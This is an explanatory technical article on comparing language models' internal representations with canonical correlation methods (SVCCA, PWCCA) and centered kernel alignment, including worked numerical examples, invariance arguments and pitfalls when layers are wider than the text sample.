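# Comparing the internal representations of language models with SVCCA and CKA

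## What it means to compare two sets of representations

A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. The intermediate lists are its internal representations. Researchers compare these representations to find out whether two models, two layers of one model, or two stages of its training process text similarly. They run the same unlabeled text through both and apply a similarity measure, a rule that turns the two resulting tables of numbers into one score. Most of this work on language models uses singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), its projection-weighted variant (PWCCA), or centered kernel alignment (CKA). SVCCA and PWCCA are based on pairs of directions that correlate across the two tables. CKA compares the similarities between examples in one table with those in the other.

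### From text to an activation matrix

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The new vectors depend on context, so the vector for "bank" comes to differ between a sentence about money and one about rivers. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and carries a running summary from one to the next. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can process the tokens in parallel, using a mechanism called attention at each layer to mix information from other tokens into each token's vector.

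Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a narrower task or on instructions. Two training runs can be identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Comparing the resulting models gives a baseline for how much two models differ by chance.

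A model's representation of a token or sentence at a given layer is the vector it produces there for that input, and each position in the vector is a neuron. Stacking the representations of n examples gives an activation matrix, with one row per example and one column per neuron. Comparing two sets of representations means comparing two such matrices, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write as X, of size n × p₁, and Y, of size n × p₂. Row i of X and row i of Y must belong to the same example, but the columns need not correspond, and the two matrices may have different numbers of them. Most measures also require centering, which means subtracting each column's average from its entries.

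Lining up the rows takes some care with language models. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, ran models of several designs on the development set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. When a model split a word into several tokens, they kept only the last token's vector, which left one row per word.

### Probing with labels, comparing without them

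Researchers had usually studied representations with probing classifiers, which are small classifiers trained on labeled data to predict a property from a model's representations. To test whether a layer encodes parts of speech, a researcher collects the layer's vectors for words with known parts of speech, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the property can be recovered from that layer. Wu and colleagues point out that this method requires annotated data and compares models only indirectly, through the classifiers' accuracies. Classifiers for two models could both reach 97% accuracy on parts of speech even if the models encode them differently and have little else in common.

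A similarity measure compares the two activation matrices directly, so anything that makes the activations vary from example to example can affect the score. The score does not show which property the representations share. A score of 0.8 could reflect shared grammar, topic or sensitivity to word frequency.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed how label-free similarity scores relate to linear probes. For any list of target values, one per example, each matrix has a best linear readout, which is the weighted sum of neurons that best reproduces the targets under some penalty. The inner product of the two sets of predictions measures how far the readouts agree. When this agreement is averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated across examples, and then normalized, it equals linear CKA under one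 penalty and the mean squared canonical correlation under another. A label-free score therefore amounts to a very large number of probes. But the average runs over arbitrary labelings, nearly all of which match no category a linguist would recognize, so two models with a high average can still disagree about the one property a researcher cares about.

### Why neurons cannot be paired off

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can miss similarities between their representations, as in the small made-up example below. Network B's activations are network A's rotated by about 53 degrees, so a row (a, b) in A becomes (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) in B.

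| Example | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| dog | 10 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| bridge | −10 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| tunnel | −10 | −5 | −2 | −11 |

Neuron 2 of network A separates cat from dog and bridge from tunnel. Its correlations with network B's two neurons are only −0.55 and 0.35, so a search for a single matching neuron in B would fail. But A's neuron 2 is exactly −0.8 times B's first neuron plus 0.6 times its second (for cat, −1.6 + 6.6 = 5). The two networks hold the same information in different coordinates.

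In real networks, some neurons have close counterparts in another network and others don't. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. They suggested that one network might spread a set of face features over six neurons and another over five, leaving one neuron without a partner. They concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the neurons that span them.

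Wu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models from 2018 and 2019, including the recurrent ELMo and the Transformers BERT and GPT. A score that matches each neuron with its most similar counterpart was high between layers of the same model but low between different models. Linear CKA on the same text was fairly high between different models too.

### Comparing distances instead: representational similarity analysis

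A way around the pairing problem had existed for almost two decades by then, and it came out of a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are similar in meaning when they lie close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this works only within one space, because comparing two networks would require first knowing that their axes mean the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that it is enough to check whether the same examples lie at the same relative distances in both networks, whatever their axes mean.

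They tested the idea on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into five color names. The networks received the samples in four different numerical encodings, with five networks per encoding. Among networks with the same encoding, the distances between samples in the hidden layer correlated above 0.87. Across three of the encodings the correlations were above 0.8, though part of that agreement was already in the inputs, since two of the three encodings were almost perfectly correlated to begin with. The fourth encoding makes a better test. It was nearly uncorrelated with the others as input, and the networks trained on it still came out only somewhat less similar to the rest. (It numbered the samples in an order sorted by color, so it did carry some information about the answer.)

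Neuroscientists had a harder version of the problem, because nobody can say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which electrode or patch of brain tissue. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) gave the distance-based solution its current name. According to *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), one of the method's first uses was to compare the same visual area in monkeys, recorded with electrodes, and in humans, recorded with brain scans, while both looked at the same pictures. *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) likens activity patterns at the level of single neurons to fingerprints, which are unique to the individual, and the function they serve to fingers, which everyone has.

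Representational similarity analysis (RSA), in the narrow sense, starts by computing a distance or similarity between every pair of rows in each activation matrix. This gives a symmetric n × n table for each matrix, so only the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal matter. RSA lists those entries for each matrix and correlates the two lists. In the example above, the distances from cat to dog (10), bridge (20) and tunnel (22.4) are the same in networks A and B, so the RSA score is 1.

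Researchers are free to choose the distance, but Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that this choice determines which changes to the activations leave the score unchanged. Kriegeskorte usually uses 1 minus the correlation between two rows, which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for opposite ones. Rotating the activations never changes the straight-line distance between rows, but it can change their correlation, because computing the correlation involves subtracting each row's average over the neurons, and a rotation can alter that average.

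### Principal components

Rotation changed every number in the example but not the shape of the cloud formed by the four points. Principal components describe that shape. The first is the direction in activation space along which the examples vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. In network A, the first component runs along neuron 1 and carries 80% of the variance, and the second runs along neuron 2 and carries 20%. Network B's components carry the same percentages but run at an angle to the neuron axes.

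The singular value decomposition computes all of this at once. It writes a centered activation matrix as a product of three matrices:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, expressed in terms of neurons. Σ has the singular values, here 20 and 10, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their squares, 400 and 100, are proportional to the variance along each component. U contains each example's position along each component, rescaled so that every column has length 1. Networks A and B have the same U and Σ but different V.

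Researchers often drop the components that carry little variance because they assume these are mostly noise. With SVCCA, they usually keep the fewest top components that account for at least 99% of the variance. If the squared singular values were 400, 90, 8 and 2, the running totals would be 80%, 98%, 99.6% and 100%, so they would keep three components.

### Which differences should not count

An invariance of a similarity measure is a change to the activations that leaves the measure's score, s(X, Y), the same. Three invariances distinguish the measures in common use.

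*Isotropic scaling* multiplies a whole matrix by one positive number. A similarity score s is invariant to it if s(X, Y) = s(αX, βY) for all positive α and β. Hardly anyone thinks this scaling should affect the score.

A similarity measure s is invariant to *orthogonal transformation* if s(X, Y) = s(XQ, YR) whenever QᵀQ = I and RᵀR = I. These transformations include rotations, reflections and any renumbering of the neurons, and they preserve all distances between activation vectors. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the way networks train justifies this invariance. If the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, as they often do, a network trained on rotated activations follows the same distribution of training paths as one trained on the originals.

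A measure invariant to *invertible linear transformation* gives the same score after any reversible linear mixing and stretching: s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB) for any invertible A and B. Such transformations can change which points are close together. For example, multiplying neuron 2 of network A by four increases the distance from cat to dog from 10 to 40 but leaves cat and bridge 20 apart, so cat is now nearer to bridge than to dog. RSA with straight-line distances falls from 1 to −0.16, while a measure with this invariance would give the same score as before.

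The main disagreement behind the choice of measure is whether it should ignore invertible linear transformations of the activations. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can absorb the change. If the activations X become XA and the next layer's weights W become A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network's output is the same. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, the amount of variance along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along directions of large variance, at least in the linear case. Second, they prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, such as 1,000 neurons and 800 sentences, some invertible matrix turns any full-rank activation matrix into any other of the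 same size, so a measure with this invariance must give them all the same score.

Canonical correlation and linear CKA can also be compared through the readouts described by Harvey and colleagues. Plain canonical correlation is invariant to any invertible linear transformation and corresponds to readouts with no penalty on large weights, so a low-variance direction counts as much as a high-variance one. Linear CKA is invariant only to orthogonal transformation and isotropic scaling, and it corresponds to readouts with a penalty on large weights. Low-variance directions count for little in linear CKA because reading them takes large weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a measure's invariances determine the kind of predictor it implicitly compares. Expecting later layers to use low-variance directions is a reason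 to prefer canonical correlation's wider invariance.

### Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap

Researchers usually score every layer of one model against every layer of another and show the results as a grid, with one model's layers down the side, the other's along the bottom, and brighter cells for higher scores. When a model is compared with itself, the diagonal is always 1, so only the rest of the grid is informative. If scores fall gradually away from the diagonal, representations change gradually with depth. Wu and colleagues found a similar band of high scores even between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, linking layers at the same relative depth. When two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer should be most similar to the same layer in the other network, and Kornblith and colleagues test similarity measures by checking whether they find this match.

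A large bright square in the grid marks a run of layers with similar representations. In an image network that Kornblith and colleagues had made eight times deeper, linear CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Probing classifiers trained on the network's layers stopped improving less than halfway up, which supports the interpretation that the later layers added almost nothing. A checkerboard can result from mixing activations taken at different points in the network. It appeared in a network with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, because the grid included activations taken both after these connections and inside the blocks. Transformers also have residual connections, so mixing sampling points can produce the same pattern in language models.

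A stripe means that one layer resembles many layers of the other model. When Wu and colleagues compared different language models, they saw stripes at the lower layers, most clearly with linear CKA. They attributed them to those layers being close to the input, which is the same words for every model. They also included untrained models with random weights, and the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of the untrained ones. A stripe near the input may therefore have little to do with what the models learned.

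## Scoring similarity with canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), introduced by Harold Hotelling in 1936, finds directions in one activation matrix that correlate with directions in another. Each direction is a weighted sum of neurons and has one value per example, so any two directions have an ordinary correlation coefficient, even if they come from different models. CCA produces a list of these correlations. SVCCA and PWCCA combine the list into one score while limiting the influence of directions with little variance.

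### How CCA finds matching directions

Take two centered activation matrices, X and Y. CCA first looks for weights w on X's neurons and v on Y's neurons that make the columns Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max (Xw)ᵀ(Yv) / (‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖)

The maximum, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation. CCA then repeats the search, requiring each new column to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix, until the smaller layer has no directions left. If the layers have p₁ and p₂ neurons and there are plenty of examples, this gives min(p₁, p₂) correlations between 0 and 1, in decreasing order.

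No actual search is necessary. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the calculation, which comes down to four steps:

1. Center each column of X and Y.
2. Whiten each matrix: X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Ỹ = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). The new columns are uncorrelated with one another and all have length 1.
3. Multiply them to get the whitened cross-covariance, M = X̃ᵀỸ.
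4. Compute the singular values of M. These are the canonical correlations.

This works because whitening gives the data the same variance in every direction. For any unit vectors a and b, the correlation between X̃a and Ỹb is therefore aᵀMb, whose largest value is M's top singular value.

In the earlier four-word example, whitening network A divides its first neuron by 20 and its second by 10, so every entry becomes 0.5 or −0.5. Network B is a rotated copy of A, and M is the rotation itself, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both singular values of M are 1, so CCA finds a perfect match. Multiplying A's second neuron by four would not change this result, because whitening would divide it by 40 instead of 10.

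The canonical correlations are also the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, where U₁ and U₂ come from the singular value decompositions X = U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ and Y = U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ. Σ₁ and Σ₂ do not appear in this formula, so the variance along each component does not affect the correlations.

The simplest overall score is the average of the correlations. Some researchers average their squares instead, which lowers weak correlations more than strong ones. Suppose a network C has the same first neuron as A, but its second neuron groups cat with tunnel and dog with bridge, with values 5, −5, −5 and 5. The correlations between A and C are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. But the shared direction carries 80% of the variance in both networks, so 0.5 arguably understates how similar they are.

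### SVCCA: removing low-variance components first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by filtering the activations before running CCA. They compute the principal components of each matrix and keep the fewest that explain 99% of its variance, say k₁ for X and k₂ for Y. They then run CCA on what remains and average the result:

SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k, where k = min(k₁, k₂)

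Both steps are necessary. Filtering alone would leave the two sets of components in different orientations, with no indication of which corresponds to which, and CCA alone counts every direction equally, including those that are mostly noise. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 directions, and each has 150 others unrelated to the other layer. Given enough examples, CCA finds 50 correlations near 1 and 150 near 0, for an average of about 0.25. If the 150 unshared directions are faint noise, filtering removes them and the score rises to about 1. If they carry substantial variance, filtering keeps them and the score stays at about 0.25. Raghu and colleagues use a similar case to show that canonical correlations alone cannot distinguish noise from useful directions that the other layer lacks.

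The SVCCA paper's evidence that networks can do without most directions comes from two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The directions that SVCCA found in a layer of 512 neurons were ranked, and the layer's output was restricted to the top 25. Without retraining, the network was almost as accurate as with all 512 neurons. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, took far more than 25. This supports discarding many directions in that network, but it does not establish that 99% is the right cutoff for a language model.

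The cutoff has two versions. In most descriptions of SVCCA, it is 99% of the variance, which is measured by adding up the squared singular values. The formula in the appendix of the paper by Raghu and colleagues adds up the singular values without squaring them, which keeps more components. In the earlier example, with squared singular values of 400, 90, 8 and 2, the variance rule kept three components. The unsquared values are about 20, 9.5, 2.8 and 1.4, and the first three make up only 96% of the total, so the appendix's rule keeps all four.

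The number of components kept affects the score in two ways. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) proved in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* that keeping more components never lowers an existing correlation and usually raises it. In one simulation, two 20-dimensional datasets with only 30 samples had three signals in common, and each had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components gave estimates fairly close to the true correlations. The estimates were too high with more components, and too low with fewer because the filter had removed part of the shared signal. Extra components also add correlations to the list, usually weaker ones, so the SVCCA average can rise or fall.

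Filtering also makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA. Kornblith and colleagues note that an invertible linear transformation leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the filter keeps the same subspace after the transformation. In the example with variances of 400, 90, 8 and 2, stretching the last direction tenfold raises its variance from 2 to 200. The 99% rule then keeps all four components instead of three, and the score can change.

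Researchers still use SVCCA on current models, often with modifications. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a study of models that turn a whole text into one vector, uses SVCCA with a fixed number of components (64 or 128) instead of a variance threshold. It fits the directions on one set of texts and reports results for separate test texts, which guards against directions that correlate only by accident in the sample used to find them. It also shuffles one model's rows to get a baseline. The correlations it reports are high across datasets and model pairs.

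*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the average correlation with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. The transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), stretches the scale near 1. Correlations of 0.98, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10 become 2.30, 1.47, 0.42 and 0.10, so the top two make up 88% of the total. The sum can exceed 1 and tends to grow with the number of components, so it is not comparable with an ordinary SVCCA score.

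### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

SVCCA still gives equal weight to every direction that survives the filter. Morcos and colleagues suspected that many of these directions don't matter to the network, and they tested this on an image network and on language models. The language models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank and in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers used CCA to compare a layer at many points during training with the same layer at the end. Many correlations were still changing well after the models' performance had leveled off.

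Morcos and colleagues then ran CCA between the layer's representations at an early point in training and at the halfway point, and picked out the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated. The top 100 remained similar to the layer's representations for the rest of training, while the bottom 100 quickly became almost uncorrelated with them. They interpreted the stable directions as signal and the unstable ones as noise that the network does not need for good performance.

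That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direction that matters only for rare words or constructions could keep changing without affecting average test performance much. A more direct test would restrict a layer to a few directions and measure accuracy, as Raghu and colleagues did with images.

PWCCA keeps all the directions but weights each one by how much of the original activations it accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction in X, written as a column with one number per example and scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column for neuron j. Then:

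α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

αᵢ = α̃ᵢ / Σₖ α̃ₖ

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

A direction gets a large weight if many neurons have large activations along it. If the correlations are 0.98, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, their plain average is 0.595. With weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, PWCCA gives 0.49 + 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.005 = 0.825. For networks A and C above, the unnormalized weights are 20 and 10, so weighting raises the score from 0.5 to 0.67.

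Morcos and colleagues checked the weighting on two artificial sets of 200 neurons, with activations for 2,000 examples. Between 20 and 199 dimensions held a signal common to both sets, up to a rotation, and the rest held unrelated noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain average fell sharply while PWCCA stayed fairly stable, with SVCCA in between. However, they made the noise weaker than the signal because they considered this typical of neural networks. The test therefore shows that PWCCA works when noise has low variance, which the weighting already assumes.

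The choice of average also affected the results on real models. In a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2, the weighted average showed lower layers converging before higher ones, but this pattern changed noticeably with the plain average.

PWCCA is asymmetric, because the weights come from only one of the two matrices. Suppose network C's first neuron had values of ±5 and its second ±10, instead of the other way round. The correlations with A would still be 1 and 0. The score would be 0.67 with A's weights, because the shared direction is the stronger one in A, but 0.33 with C's weights. According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), the original implementation takes the weights from the matrix with fewer dimensions. This rule doesn't determine which weights to use for two layers of the same Transformer, which usually have equal widths. Kornblith and colleagues added the scores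 computed with each matrix's weights to get a symmetric measure.

Rotating X's neurons can change the PWCCA score because the formula sums the absolute values of dot products. If a direction's dot products with two neurons are 20 and 0, a rotation can change them to 12 and 16. The sum of squares remains 400, but the sum of absolute values rises from 20 to 28. These sums can change by different factors for different directions, which can alter the score. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence on rotation. When X has no more neurons than Y, the squared version equals the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. PWCCA is closely related to that regression score and has the same asymmetry.

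Google's code for both methods, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), has been read-only since January 2023. Its tutorial, also available as notebook.community's *Introduction*, compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained separately on handwritten digits. Each layer has 500 neurons. The tutorial uses 10,000 test images and repeats each calculation on random noise of the same size.

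| Score | Two trained networks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 500 correlations | 0.407 | 0.191 |
| SVCCA with 20 components | 0.733 | 0.035 |
| PWCCA | 0.715 | 0.192 |

The same pair of layers scores 0.41 or 0.73 depending on the method, so comparing values from different methods is not very informative. SVCCA has the widest gap between networks and noise here, but it requires choosing how many components to keep, and the 20 used here account for only 51% of the summed singular values. PWCCA doesn't require that choice. Its noise score is as high as the plain average's because random noise varies about equally in every direction, so the weights are nearly equal. The tutorial describes both methods as heuristics and warns that low-variance directions may be meaningful in some networks, such as those whose neurons saturate at a maximum or minimum value.

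Morcos and colleagues also considered averaging only the statistically significant canonical correlations, using Bartlett's test to estimate how many there are. They left this for later work because the test has to be run repeatedly and takes a lot of computation.

### When a layer has more neurons than there are examples

CCA cannot distinguish between layers when they are wide and the text sample is small. This follows from the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covers every similarity measure s that is invariant to invertible linear transformation. If X and Y are n × p activation matrices of rank n (so p is at least n, and no example's row is a linear combination of the others), then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third matrix Z.

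The proof extends X, which has n independent rows of length p, to a square invertible matrix X′ by adding p − n suitable rows, and extends Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. Since the measure ignores invertible linear transformations, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). Setting Z = X shows that any such Y is as similar to X as X is to itself.

Consider a layer of 4,096 neurons and a sample of 3,000 sentences, with one row per sentence. Each neuron's column has 3,000 entries, and after centering they must sum to zero, which leaves 2,999 dimensions. The 4,096 columns of a full-rank layer span all of them, and so do the columns of any other full-rank layer of that width. Every direction in one layer then has an exact copy in the other. There are 2,999 canonical correlations, all equal to 1, and plain CCA returns 1 even if one layer comes from a trained model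 and the other contains random numbers. PWCCA returns 1 as well, since a weighted average of ones is still 1. (XᵀX has no inverse in this case, so software has to use the U₁ᵀU₂ route or add a small constant to the diagonal.)

Doubling the sample to 6,000 sentences would not be enough. Two subspaces must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than those of the space containing them, and *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) points out that each dimension of the overlap produces a correlation of exactly 1. Centered data from 6,000 examples span at most 5,999 dimensions, so two layers of 4,096 neurons overlap in at least 4,096 + 4,096 − 5,999 = 2,193 dimensions, and their average correlation cannot fall below 0.53. In the four-word example, two neurons on each side and three dimensions after centering also guarantee one perfect correlation, so networks A and C could not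 have scored below 0.5.

Truncating to fewer components can prevent these forced correlations. According to Song and colleagues, the numbers of components kept on the two sides should add up to no more than the number of examples (or one fewer, after centering). Keeping 100 components from each 4,096-neuron layer easily satisfies this condition with 3,000 sentences. Unrelated random data would still score about 0.15, because CCA always finds some accidental correlation, but real similarity can score well above that.

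A 99% variance threshold can still keep many components. If the variance is spread out enough that each side needs 1,600 components to reach 99%, at least 201 correlations are again exactly 1. The number of components kept is therefore worth reporting with any SVCCA score.

Scores can be inflated well before this limit. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) generated pairs of independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 examples and 128 to 2,048 columns. They tested measures including CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA, and found that raw similarity scores rose with the ratio of columns to examples. Wider models can therefore look more alike on a fixed sample of text simply because they are wider.

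The calculation also becomes numerically unstable when the number of neurons is close to the number of examples. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) leaves SVCCA and PWCCA out of its comparisons on small batches because their results varied from one random batch to the next and the singular value decomposition sometimes failed to converge.

The most direct remedy is to use more rows. The tutorial recommends five to ten times as many examples as neurons, or roughly 20,000 to 41,000 examples for 4,096 neurons. This is much easier to reach with one row per token than with one row per sentence. When Kornblith and colleagues analyzed translation models, 3,000 sentences gave them 75,804 tokens, more than 18 times the width of a 4,096-neuron layer.

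## Scoring similarity with centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two layers' representations are. Like RSA, it records how similar every pair of examples is in a table for each layer, then measures how closely the two tables agree. Kornblith and colleagues proposed using it to compare neural networks in 2019, partly because it can give different scores to different layers even when they have more neurons than there are examples. When dot products measure the similarity between examples, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier published in 1976.

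### From dot products to a score

Linear CKA, the version that uses dot products, takes four steps. Networks A and C from the earlier examples can illustrate them. In both, neuron 1 is 10 for cat and dog and −10 for bridge and tunnel. Neuron 2 is either 5 or −5, but it gives cat the same value as bridge in A and the same value as tunnel in C.

CKA first computes the dot product of every pair of rows within each matrix, which gives the n × n tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. In network A, cat is (10, 5) and dog is (10, −5), so their dot product is 100 − 25 = 75.

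| Pair | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Any word with itself | 125 | 125 |
| cat, dog | 75 | 75 |
| bridge, tunnel | 75 | 75 |
| cat, bridge | −75 | −125 |
| dog, tunnel | −75 | −125 |
| cat, tunnel | −125 | −75 |
| dog, bridge | −125 | −75 |

The second step is to center each table by subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean. In matrix form, the centered table is HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of ones. *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on aligning vision and language models, notes that this gives the same result as subtracting each neuron's mean activation before taking dot products. Networks A and C are already centered, so their tables stay the same.

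Centering matters when activations share a large offset. Suppose one network has a single neuron with values 105, 105, 95 and 95 on four inputs, and another has a single neuron with values 105, 95, 95 and 105 on the same inputs. The two neurons are uncorrelated, but every dot product between inputs' activations is close to 10,000 in both networks, so the uncentered tables of dot products have an alignment of 0.995. After centering, the alignment is 0. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), kernel alignment dates from 2001, and a 2012 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues highlighted the practical importance of centering.

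The third step is to compute the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centered tables. For networks A and C, this sum is 160,000, and dividing it by 3² gives an HSIC of about 17,778.

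That number depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in A would multiply it by four. The last step removes this dependence by dividing by each table's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

Pairing each network's table with itself gives a sum of 170,000. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, so CKA is 160,000/170,000, or 0.94. For the same two networks, the plain average of the canonical correlations was 0.5 and PWCCA was 0.67.

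CKA is the cosine similarity between the two centered tables, with each table written out as one long list. When the tables contain dot products, CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when the centered tables are proportional, as they are for network A and its rotated copy B. The usual estimate of HSIC is biased on small samples, but an unbiased version exists.

CKA is also closely related to RSA. The entries of a centered table sum to zero, so the cosine similarity between two centered tables equals their ordinary correlation. RSA correlates only the entries below the diagonal and normally doesn't center the tables. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a distance built from HSIC without CKA's normalization, and notes that this distance is proportional to the distance between centered tables of squared straight-line distances. Squared distances and dot products therefore give the same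 comparison once the tables are centered.

### Computing the same score from neurons

Linear CKA can also be computed from dot products between neurons. For centered activation matrices,

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The left side compares similarities between examples. The right side takes the dot product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y, squares the results and adds them up. After division by (n − 1)², it is the sum of the squared covariances between the two layers' neurons. The full score becomes

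CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The first neurons of networks A and C have a dot product of 400, and the other three pairs of neurons have dot products of 0, so the numerator is again 400² = 160,000.

The two forms need different amounts of computation. For a sample of 75,804 tokens, comparing examples takes about 5.7 billion dot products, whereas comparing neurons between two layers of 4,096 takes only 16.8 million. With 3,000 sentences, comparing examples takes fewer. Neither form requires a singular value decomposition, a cutoff or a choice of which layer supplies the weights.

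### How variance affects the score

Principal components show how CKA and CCA differ. Let aᵢ be the examples' positions along the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the component's variance. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. If p₁ is the number of neurons in the smaller layer, the mean squared canonical correlation is

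Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / p₁

and linear CKA is

Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Both formulas measure the overlap between every component of one layer and every component of the other. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) likewise describes linear CKA as CCA with its correlations weighted by eigenvalues (the λs and μs here).

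Because of this weighting, stretching a representation can change its CKA score but not its CCA score. For example, multiplying network A's second neuron by four lowers the linear CKA between the stretched and original networks to 0.47, because that neuron now accounts for 80% of the variance instead of 20%.

Kornblith and colleagues also describe a family of scores that connects CCA to linear CKA. Adding a penalty κ on large weights to CCA multiplies each overlap by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) and μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ). When κ = 0, both factors equal 1 and, for layers of equal width, the suitably normalized score is the mean squared canonical correlation. As κ grows, the factors become proportional to the variances λᵢ and μⱼ, and the score approaches linear CKA. They do not recommend intermediate values for exploratory work, because researchers would have to choose κ and it would be less clear what "similarity" means.

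A few components can account for most of the agreement. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image networks trained from different starting weights. In a late layer of 64 neurons, the shared subspace had only about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes the networks had learned to distinguish.

### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity between two examples. Besides the dot product, Kornblith and colleagues tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

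k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples. At a fraction of 0.2, two examples separated by the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, so only near neighbors affect the score much. At 0.4 their similarity is 0.04, and at 0.8 it is 0.46.

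Setting σ in proportion to the median distance also makes RBF CKA invariant to isotropic scaling. Doubling all the activations doubles both the distances and σ, so every similarity stays the same. *REEF* (2024), which uses CKA to compare language models, proves this invariance for both kernels.

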